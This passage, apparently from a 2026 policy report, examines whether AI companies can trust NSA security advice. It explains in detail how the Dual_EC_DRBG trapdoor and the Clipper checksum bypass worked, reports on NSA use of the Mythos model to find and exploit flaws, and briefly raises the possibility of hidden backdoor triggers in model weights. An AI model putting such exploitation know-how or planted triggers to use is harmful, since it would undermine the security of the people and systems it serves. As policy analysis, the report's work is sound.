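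The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the ODNI, was the American government's natural channel for this sort of advice, since it was created to coordinate counterintelligence policy and alert industry. It doesn't investigate suspects, which is the FBI's job, so a company that suspects an employee would gain little from calling it.

By 2026 the joint warnings had turned to AI-enabled hacking. In a statement published on June 22, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber defense agencies, including the NSA's cybersecurity director and the acting head of CISA, said they expect frontier AI to transform hacking within months rather than years (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They tell executives to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for break-ins,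 though they concede that none of these actions is new.

Other agencies repeated the message that week. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) stresses how quickly frontier AI can find and exploit software flaws, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged organizations across Canada to act. All three address the possible victims of AI-assisted hacking, such as banks and hospitals. The joint statement does not mention insiders or theft from AI developers, though the advice on logins would help against both.

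There is no good evidence that any of these warnings changed what AI companies do. Ding gave his Beijing talk about five weeks after the Stanford meeting, and two weeks after that Google's investigator accepted his promise and closed the file. Five weeks is too short for a fair test, and Google's failures were in carrying out rules it already had. But nobody has published a better test, such as a comparison of how many suspected thefts companies referred to the FBI before and after 2023. The FBI would have these figures and could release totals without naming a company.

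It is also unclear how closely the FBI now works with the AI companies. After Ding's conviction, the head of its San Francisco office praised the bureau's collaboration with Google, but the trial record shows the FBI responding quickly to one referral, after an outsider had already told Google where to look.

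## An agency that both protects and breaks into systems

The NSA promises on its AI Security Center's page to bring "a hacker mindset to defense". Other parts of the agency break into foreign networks, and that experience makes its advice valuable. But an AI company might hesitate to take the NSA's advice on which encryption, chips or software to use, because the agency could recommend something it knows how to break.

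The center's record is too short and too secret to settle this. The NSA's record on civilian encryption is a better test, because the agency has advised on it since the 1970s and enough information has become public to judge that advice.

### DES: strong tables and a short key

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher that businesses and civilian agencies could use. IBM submitted one. The bureau had little expertise in codes, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design, and in 1977 it adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Banks relied on it for decades.

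DES scrambles 64 bits of a message at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes some key bits into half of the block and passes the result through eight small tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is shuffling and adding that an attacker could undo with simple algebra, so its strength depends on the tables. An IBM mathematician recalled that the tables came back from Washington changed. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the tables were chosen, and many academics suspected a hidden weakness.

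They were wrong about the tables. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits, and watches how the differences spread. If a table turns a given input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can use that pattern to work out bits of the key. DES resisted this surprisingly well. The attack needed about 140 trillion (2^47) chosen messages, which made it useless in practice. Versions of DES with randomly chosen tables were much weaker.

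Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. IBM kept the attack secret after talking to the NSA, which didn't want other countries to learn the method. It is still disputed how much the NSA contributed to the strengthening. A Senate inquiry in 1978 concluded only that the agency had assisted indirectly. At the least, the NSA knew of a weakness that the public didn't, and let IBM fix it.

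The key, however, has 56 bits, a compromise after the agency had wanted 48, according to a declassified internal NSA history. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in 20 hours. Few organisations besides an intelligence agency would have paid for one.

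In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so trying all 2^56 keys would have taken a little over nine days, and an average search, which covers half of them, about four and a half. It found its first key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. Each bit added to a key doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed more than six years to try every 64-bit key and only 52 minutes for every 48-bit one.

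The NSA helped fix a flaw that almost nobody else could have found, and supported a key length that only someone with a very large budget could break at the time. Both choices suited an agency that wanted to protect American banks from criminals and keep reading other people's messages. Outsiders worried most about the tables, which they couldn't check, but the real weakness was the publicly known key length.

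### The Clipper chip: a spare key in government hands

The NSA openly sought government access to encrypted calls through the Clipper chip, which the Clinton White House announced in April 1993 for use in secure telephones. The chip used an NSA cipher called Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key and was far stronger than DES. But it also relied on key escrow, meaning that someone else keeps a copy of the key. The manufacturer gave each chip a permanent secret key, and two agencies, NIST and a Treasury office, each held half of it. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect the halves and decrypt the calls.

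They also needed the temporary key for each call. The chip therefore sent a 128-bit string, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the conversation. It contained the call's 80-bit key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key; a 32-bit number identifying the chip; and a 16-bit checksum, computed from the other data to detect tampering. The chip encrypted the whole string with another key, common to all the chips. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong, so users couldn't simply leave the string out.

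Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in 1994. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 will pass. Blaze could feed random strings to a chip of his own until it accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average at about 38 milliseconds per try. He could then send that string in place of the real one. The receiving chip would decrypt the message as usual, but an investigator who unlocked the string would find a meaningless chip number and a useless key. The delay made the method impractical for phone calls but workable for files and email.

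A user could thus have the NSA's strong cipher without the government's spare key. The government had invited five outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack in secret. They found nothing wrong with the cipher, but their published findings did not cover the escrow system around it. (Skipjack has held up reasonably well since the NSA declassified it in 1998.) The telephones sold poorly, mostly to the government, and the project faded within a few years.

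The flaw Blaze found looks like an honest mistake, since it hurt the agency's own side. Clipper is better evidence of what happens when one device has to provide both protection and access. The designers had to make the chip more complex to give the government access, and the part they added failed.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: random numbers that someone could predict

Encryption needs random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can guess a computer's keys doesn't have to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was roughly a thousand times slower than the others, and its designers never explained their choice of a central constant.

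The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives a point written sP. Computing sP from s and P is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and sP to s when the numbers are large. The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q, and the generator keeps one secret number s, its state. Write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A. At each step the generator does two things:

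- it replaces the state: new s = x(sP);
- it uses the new s to produce output: r = x(sQ), without the first 16 of its 256 bits.

Now suppose that someone knows a number e such that P = eQ. She sees one block of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. The right one gives her r, and from r she can calculate the point sQ. (Two points on the curve share each first coordinate, but they are mirror images and either will do.) Then she multiplies by e:

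e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, from which she can compute every later output. She can tell which of the 65,536 guesses was right by comparing her predictions with the next few bytes. For example, if e were 7 and s were 5, P would be 7Q. She would see 5Q and multiply it by 7 to get 35Q, which equals 5P.

Someone who knows e, the secret number relating the points P and Q, needs only about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict what it will produce next. An eavesdropper can often collect that much just by listening, because many secure connections begin by sending random bytes in the open and then draw the secret key from the same generator. Whoever chose the points could have chosen e first, but anyone else would have to calculate it from P and Q, which no one knows how to do in practice.

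Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone, since they could show that the trapdoor was possible but not that anyone held e. Schneier warned his readers against the generator that autumn. NIST kept the generator in the standard. An appendix explained how users could make their own points, but products seeking government certification had to use the published ones.

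In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on NSA documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that described an effort to influence encryption standards so the agency could exploit them. The *Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm suspicions that the NSA had engineered a weakness in one standardized random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the generator within days and removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

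No outsider has proved that the NSA has e. Together, the generator's authorship, the unexplained point, the memos and the reported payment are strong evidence that it does. In 2015 the agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, conceded in a mathematical journal that the NSA should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as outsiders showed that a trapdoor was possible. He did not say how the NSA had chosen the points.

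Later events also undermined the idea that only the NSA could use such a trapdoor. Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, had used the generator with its own Q. In 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorized code in its software, and cryptographers who examined the code discovered that an intruder had replaced Q years earlier. The intruder could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

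The Dual_EC_DRBG episode complicates the case for putting a civilian body between the NSA and AI companies. NIST, itself a civilian agency, published the algorithm despite its own doubts because it trusted the NSA's expertise. In 2014, NIST's outside advisers concluded that it could keep consulting the NSA but had to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. A civilian office that tests AI models would need its own specialists for the same reason.

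### Report a flaw or keep it

Most software flaws are accidents, and nobody has to plant them. When the NSA finds one in a widely used product, it can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone, or stay silent and use it to break into foreign systems that run the same product. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how the government decides. The White House published its charter in 2017. In outline:

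1. An agency that finds a flaw not yet publicly known submits it. The NSA acts as secretariat.
2. The other agencies have five working days to say whether they agree with what the finder wants to do.
3. If they don't agree, they negotiate, and a board of about ten departments and agencies can decide by majority vote. Commerce, Treasury and State have seats alongside the Pentagon and the CIA.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, someone normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it chooses secrecy, it must look at the flaw again within a year.

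The board weighs a flaw's value for spying against how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. Under the charter, agreements with private companies or foreign partners can limit the government's freedom to disclose a flaw.

Few figures on the process are public. It led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 came from earlier years, so the government had withheld about a quarter of them before deciding to disclose them. ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 the makers have fixed, because the agencies don't collect that information, so nobody can say how much the disclosures improved security.

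The larger gap is the number of flaws that the government kept. The 39 flaws disclosed in 2023 were nearly all of those reviewed if agencies reviewed 45, but only a tenth if they reviewed 400. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report with the number submitted and the number that never went through review. The public part should have appeared every year since 2018, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, but the ODNI had released only the one for 2023. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but that figure doesn't show when it disclosed them. An agency could use a flaw for years, report it once it was no longer needed, and count it among the 91 percent.

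The NSA's EternalBlue tool shows the danger of keeping a software flaw secret. It exploited an error in how Windows shares files over a network. Windows miscalculated the size of one kind of message, so an attacker could write past the memory set aside for it and run their own code without a password or any action by the user. Former NSA employees told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA hacking tools. The agency reportedly then warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

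On May 12 the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. American officials blamed North Korea. In June the NotPetya attack, which they attributed to the Russian military, exploited it too and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. The victims had at least two months to install Microsoft's fix, so the NSA doesn't bear all the blame. But if it had reported the flaw in, say, 2012, the fix would have reached most of those machines long before the attacks.

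The NSA has also disclosed flaws that would have been useful for spying. In January 2020 it took public credit for the first time for reporting a flaw to Microsoft, an error in how Windows 10 checked the digital certificates that authenticate websites and software. Windows checked that a certificate, which also relies on elliptic curves, had a trusted organization's public key, but not that it used the standard starting point on the curve. A forger could choose a different starting point for which he knew the matching secret, and then sign anything in that organization's name. The ability to pose as a trusted website is very valuable to an agency that intercepts communications. The critical Exchange flaws that the NSA's collaboration center reported were similarly useful.

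These cases prove that protection sometimes wins. They can't show how often, because the flaws that the NSA kept don't get press releases.

### Mythos at the NSA

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it is very good at finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them. The company gave the model to selected organisations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. The NSA was reportedly one of the original 40 (TechRepublic, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two sources, reported that the NSA was using the preview version by April 2026, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, insisted that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

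According to TechRepublic, the NSA reportedly first used Mythos on its own systems, then began testing Microsoft's for weaknesses, and then started exploring the model's use in attacks. The last step comes from a *Financial Times* report, which other outlets relayed with varying confidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the NSA already uses it for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers placed at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. It adds that the model could be used against networks in China or Iran and that the engineers' role in active operations is unclear. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* also reports offensive use, but TechRepublic says nobody knows whether Mythos has been used in live operations.

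A later *New York Times* account, summarized by Defense One, was more cautious. Current and former officials said the use was experimental, with the NSA testing the defenses of American military networks and seeing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. (Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, the next version, in an export-control dispute.) The agency probably wasn't looking for weaknesses in foreign networks in order to repair them, though finding a weakness isn't the same as breaking in.

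At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Rudd, the NSA's director. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, so he had a reason to choose a vivid example.

Warner was describing a test that the government ran on its own networks, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains, but social media users turned his remark into news that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in the *Economist*, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the words literally, that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. An unnamed American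 official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appeared in NDTV's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The official said that Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but cautioned that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also stresses the difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

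The official's version is the safer one to believe, but it is still unflattering to the NSA, which helps protect the government's classified networks. A commercial model found holes in those networks within hours, so the company is evidently helping the agency as well.

### Where the comparison with encryption holds

American and Chinese developers run much of the same software. Programs such as vLLM and Ollama, which load a model and answer users' requests, are free for anyone to download. Researchers at Google counted 212 flaws disclosed in this kind of software in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Nearly a quarter were of types that can let an attacker get past a firewall, use up the victim's chips or extract checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights.

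If the NSA found a new flaw of this kind, it could exploit the flaw to see what a Chinese developer had built, or report it and protect every American developer who runs the program. The agency faced the same choice with EternalBlue, but here model weights would be at stake. The AI Security Center would probably argue for reporting the flaw, but it doesn't decide alone. A company that takes the NSA's help should therefore assume that the agency may know of flaws it hasn't mentioned.

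The older cases also suggest how to treat unexplained advice. The tables in DES and the point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG looked equally suspicious at first, because the government published both without explaining how they were chosen. The DES tables turned out to make the cipher stronger, while Q was almost certainly a backdoor. A company can't tell such cases apart by trusting or distrusting the NSA in general, but it can ask for the reasoning, have its own specialists check it, and insist on generating any secret values itself. Dual_EC_DRBG's designers could have removed most of the suspicion by deriving Q from a public formula that left them no choice of value.

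### Where it fails

The NSA had a motive to weaken encryption because its targets used the same standards as American banks. It has much less reason to leave an American company's model weights badly protected, because it can get the model by asking or paying, and a theft by China would only strengthen an opponent. Its advice on protecting weights is therefore more trustworthy than the history of encryption would suggest. It might be a less reliable adviser on protecting users' conversations, because a service with many foreign users holds messages that a signals intelligence agency would like to read.

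Outsiders would also find it harder to catch a trap in a model than in a cryptographic standard. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published formulas to see that Dual_EC_DRBG could have a trapdoor. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in the same way, so a hidden trigger that made the model misbehave on a certain phrase might survive any inspection. No public evidence shows that the NSA has ever planted such a trigger or asked a company to. But a company can't offer its customers the sort of proof that a cryptographer can, so it would be wise not to let any agency handle its training data unsupervised.

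AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. Doing so makes sense only if others are unlikely to find them soon, and models like Mythos make that less likely. In a June letter to the government, described by NDTV, more than 100 security experts and executives said Mythos was "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but not uniquely good. The Google researchers counted 5,045 flaws published in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Only about one in 431 of the year's published flaws had been seen in use by attackers, so most are harmless in practice, but attackers used one, found by an AI agent, within four days of its publication.

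Michael Daniel, who helped run the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026), written with Jason Healey, that the coming flood of flaws requires changes to the process. He also notes that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws too dangerous to keep and wanted to report them. The case for reporting grows stronger as more people have tools that can find the same flaws. The NSA must also consider its own networks, which run on ordinary software. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's classified internal network suffered outages for two days in November 2026, which Clayton attributed to maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language.

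To handle the flood of reports, Trump ordered a clearinghouse in June, now called Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says it removes duplicate reports and passes confirmed flaws to the makers of the affected products through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much, though the program could help organisations decide what to repair first. The NSA's involvement is a concern for companies that send in their findings, because any agency with access to the list would know about each flaw before the repair was ready and could use it to break into foreign systems in the meantime. A firm rule barring the NSA's spies from the list until the repairs are out would remove the problem.

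The most important difference is that a cipher only keeps secrets. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* quotes the *Economist*, which describes encryption as potent but narrow and AI as "far more powerful and versatile". The NSA could strengthen or weaken DES, but it couldn't use DES to search a Chinese network for holes, as it can with Mythos. The agency that decides which models count as covered frontier models also wants their hacking ability for its own operations. It would probably spot a dangerous model, but it would be an odd choice to advise a company on whether to make the next one less capable of attack.

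The NSA could also use its early access to such a model, up to 30 days under the June order, to look for flaws in everyone's software. The VEP charter ought to cover whatever it finds, but the allowance for private agreements might exclude some flaws, depending on the terms of access. An AI company could address this by requiring in its contract that software makers be told of any flaw the government finds with the model.

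## What US law lets intelligence agencies do at home

An AI company that accepts the NSA's help brings an agency that collects foreign intelligence into an American business. Congress and several presidents have tried to limit when that may happen and on what terms. What the law allows depends on the agency, whose information it wants, and whether the company has agreed.

What the agencies may do also depends on who counts as a "US person". The term covers citizens, permanent residents and companies, as House Intelligence Committee Democrats note in a fact sheet on surveillance. A company incorporated in the United States qualifies unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so OpenAI and Anthropic are US persons. An engineer at either company on a temporary visa is not, and the agencies may handle information about that engineer more freely.

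### What each agency may do

When Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, it denied the agency police and subpoena powers and any part in internal security. So the CIA can't investigate an AI company's staff, even if the company asks it to. It may talk to willing Americans, such as a researcher just home from a conference in Beijing, and tell the FBI what its sources abroad report.

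Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the general rules for all the agencies. Agencies may collect information about a US person only if it falls into a listed category, such as public information, foreign intelligence or information collected with the person's consent, and only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The CIA may not carry out electronic surveillance inside the United States, except for training, testing and countermeasures. With narrow exceptions, only the FBI may search premises there without consent or follow a US person. Officers may join an American organization without disclosing whom they work for only under approved procedures, and officers outside the FBI generally may not join one to influence what it does. For example, an NSA officer could not lawfully take a job at an AI company under a false identity to change its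 policy on releasing models.

Reagan's Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies contract with American companies without revealing who the customer is, so an AI company may have intelligence customers it doesn't know about. Any president can rewrite the order, and it gives a private person no right to sue over a violation. A contract can't fix either weakness.

The NSA's authority to protect computers is strongest for systems that hold government secrets. In National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), issued in 1990, President George H. W. Bush made the NSA Director the national manager for the security of national security systems, including those that contractors run for the government. If an AI company runs a copy of its model on a classified network for the Pentagon, the NSA's standards apply to that copy, but not to the company's training clusters, its office network or the servers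 it uses for ordinary customers. In 1984, President Reagan had issued a broader directive that gave the NSA a role in protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which put the civilian bureau that is now NIST in charge of standards for the government's unclassified systems.

On an ordinary private network, the NSA can therefore only offer help, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum did not change that. In the best-known earlier case, the *Washington Post* reported in 2010 that Google, after hackers in China had broken into it, was arranging for the NSA's help on terms that would keep the agency away from users' searches and email. EPIC asked for the records, the NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. A company can agree to sensible limits on the NSA's help, but its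 customers may never learn whether it did.

The FBI's lead role in counterintelligence at home also rests on Executive Order 12333. The DNI has no surveillance teams, but he and the Attorney General together run the legal process for compelling American companies to help collect intelligence.

### Section 702, step by step

That process is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The original act of 1978 requires a court order for each target. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to let the agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), written by the research staff who advise Congress, it works roughly as follows:

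1. The Attorney General and the DNI write a certification. They describe how officials will choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what comes in, but they don't list the targets.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves the certification for up to a year or orders changes.
3. The two officials send directives to "electronic communication service providers". Lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, in Wiley Rein's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, describe these as compulsory legal process.
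4. Analysts pick the targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad, and submit an email address or phone number for each. No judge approves the individual names.
5. Email and similar providers hand over the target's communications. Phone and internet companies also give access to traffic on the internet's main lines, as Grayer (2026), in *FISA*, explains for CNN.
6. The agencies store the results and search them later.

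If a target writes to an American, the American's side of the conversation is stored too. FBI staff may then search for the American by name without a warrant, provided a supervisor or attorney approves and they write down their reasons. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports official 2025 figures of 349,823 targets and 7,413 such searches by the FBI, down from 119,383 searches in 2022.

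Under Section 702, the agencies may not target a US person, or target a foreigner abroad in order to target someone in the United States. So they may not use Section 702 to collect an AI company's research or the messages of its staff in California, whatever their nationality.

### Whether it reaches AI companies

The definition of a provider, which long predates commercial chatbots, includes companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. A company that runs the public's text through a model and stores the conversations seems to fit. No published ruling settles the point, but a lawyer for an AI company would be rash to assume that the definition doesn't cover the company.

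In April 2024, Congress widened the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or might do so. Congress excluded hotels and other public accommodations, dwellings, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centers, which appear to be the reason for the change. The surveillance court had ruled that a company didn't count as a provider, and the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that the dispute was about a data center.

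Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that the government can now demand help from "a dizzying range" of American companies and organizations. The Justice Department told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it uses the new wording only for the kind of service that the court had excluded, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). Both can be right, since Goitein is describing what the text permits and the department is describing its current practice, which a later Attorney General could change. A pending Senate bill would repeal the wider definition.

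The demand an AI company could realistically face is for a foreign user's conversations. People tell chatbots a good deal, and the company usually holds the text in readable form, whereas the operator of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service can't read its users' messages. A company that deletes conversations quickly has less to hand over. Model weights are different because they aren't anybody's communications. No published ruling has addressed whether the duty to assist could extend to changing a model's behaviour for one targeted user.

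The same power could help the companies. An employee of a Chinese AI company who queries Claude through a thousand accounts is a foreigner abroad, and his queries are stored on an American company's servers. If he falls within a category the court has approved, the government could compel the company to hand over his traffic, then compare it with what other companies hold. The categories officials have disclosed include foreign governments and entities related to them, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drugs. A private AI company fits the first only if it has ties to its government, so the September advisory's unexplained claim that the Chinese government was aware may matter legally as well as politically.

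Section 702 also affects hiring. Since 2024, the law has required that agencies be able to search communications collected under it when they vet foreigners travelling to the United States. A foreign researcher applying for a visa to join an AI company could go through that check, but an American colleague would not.

### The law's status in December 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress first extended it by ten days, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). On April 30, the House voted 261 to 111 for a second extension of about six weeks, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), an NPR report. Members could not agree whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans, and the law lapsed on June 12.

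Collection under Section 702 has continued since the law lapsed. Orders and directives already in force last until they expire, as does the legal protection for companies that obey them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, which allows collection until March 17, 2027. In the meantime, a company that refuses a directive risks a fine of $250,000 a day, and the court has 30 days to rule on a challenge, Goitein said in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In 2008, the court enforced directives under an expired predecessor law against a company later identified as Yahoo. An AI company that received its first directive after the lapse might have a better argument than Yahoo did, but it would probably still lose.

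Clayton told Congress in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter citing The Intercept. He still wanted a quick renewal so that providers wouldn't start refusing to cooperate. If nothing passes by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each of the 350,000 targets, which is hardly feasible.

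Supporters want to renew the law before January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Senator Ron Wyden, the leading critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). By early December, Congress had not renewed the law.

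### The 2015 law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency CISA, makes it safer for companies to volunteer information. It mainly covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious internet address or a description of how an intruder got in. A company that shares these in the way the Act requires is protected from lawsuits. It also gets an antitrust exemption for sharing with competitors and keeps its trade secrets and legal privilege, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Agencies may use the information for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, including prosecuting trade-secret theft, but not to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. This partly addresses the worry that Clayton offers companies help while advising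 on how to regulate them, though only for information that counts as an indicator.

To get the shield against lawsuits, a company generally has to send its indicators through the Department of Homeland Security, which shares them with other agencies, including the NSA. Congress let the president add a second channel but expressly barred the Defense Department and the NSA from that role. A company that reports only to the NSA's AI Security Center may therefore lose some protection.

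The other detail is that Congress's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Distillers who use false identities and resellers to get around blocks do more than that, and many buy access on business terms. But a cautious antitrust lawyer could still hesitate to let OpenAI and Anthropic exchange lists of suspect customers, which is much of what the agencies' advisory tells them to do.

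The law has lapsed twice, first on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and restored it retroactively on February 3, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. Industry groups warned that without the law, Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, is "fundamentally at risk," as quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House version of the defense bill would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If that doesn't happen, the next stopgap funding bill may extend the law briefly, as the last one did. In early December, negotiators were discussing a stopgap into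 late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

### A warning about a named employee

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message abroad in which a foreign intelligence officer boasts that he has recruited an engineer at a California AI company, and he names her. She is an American citizen, and the company knows nothing about it.

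By default the NSA hides the names of US persons in its reports, so most readers would see only that a US person at a US company was involved. It may include a name when the reader needs it to understand the intelligence, or when the person may be working for a foreign power. Both conditions are met here, so the NSA can send her name to the FBI. By law, agencies must tell the FBI immediately when they learn that someone may have given classified information to a foreign power. That duty doesn't cover a company's unclassified weights, but the NSA would almost certainly pass the lead on anyway. The CIA could look into the recruiter overseas, but not into her.

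The FBI can start by checking public records, interviewing people and watching her in the street. To read her private messages, it needs an order from the surveillance court under the older part of FISA, which hasn't lapsed. The judge must find probable cause that she is an agent of a foreign power, and one officer's boast may not be enough. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve the surveillance first but must apply to the court within seven days. If the recruiter worked for a private start-up, as Linwei Ding's did, the FBI probably couldn't get this order and would need an ordinary criminal warrant.

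They could also search the data collected under Section 702 for her name. Christopher Wray defended such searches when he was FBI director, arguing that agents usually run them too early to show a court probable cause. A federal judge ruled in February 2025 that agents normally need a warrant for them, and the government's use of the evidence in that case is still on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The search could clear her within an hour or expose a real spy. If she is innocent, it could also let agents read years of her correspondence with a foreign friend because a stranger was showing off.

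Telling the company is harder than telling the FBI. The message is classified, and the NSA must agree before the FBI shares its contents. The company's security chief can see it only if she holds a clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs to know. If no one at the company qualifies, officials can write an unclassified version, perhaps telling the company that a foreign service is interested in its chip team and that it should check recent downloads. An emergency exception lets officials tell uncleared people, but it is for threats to life or for defending the homeland, and officials might not extend it to a theft.

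The government may also choose not to warn the company. US intelligence agencies must warn people whom someone plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap, but they have no equivalent duty to warn a company that its model weights are about to be stolen. The FBI might prefer to watch the engineer for months to identify her handler. That could be the right decision for the country, but the company would keep losing files in the meantime.

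Once warned, the company can search its own systems under its workplace rules. It has to be careful about searching on the FBI's instructions, because a court may then treat it as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. If the search finds nothing, the company still can't show the warning to anyone, and it no longer fully trusts the employee.

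The engineer would lose some of these protections if she were in California on a work visa. The NSA wouldn't have to mask her name, and the FBI could meet a somewhat easier test for a surveillance order. If she then flew home for a holiday, analysts could target her under Section 702 without going to a judge, but only until she came back.

### What the company's consent changes

A company that signs an agreement with the NSA removes some legal obstacles and leaves others exactly where they were.

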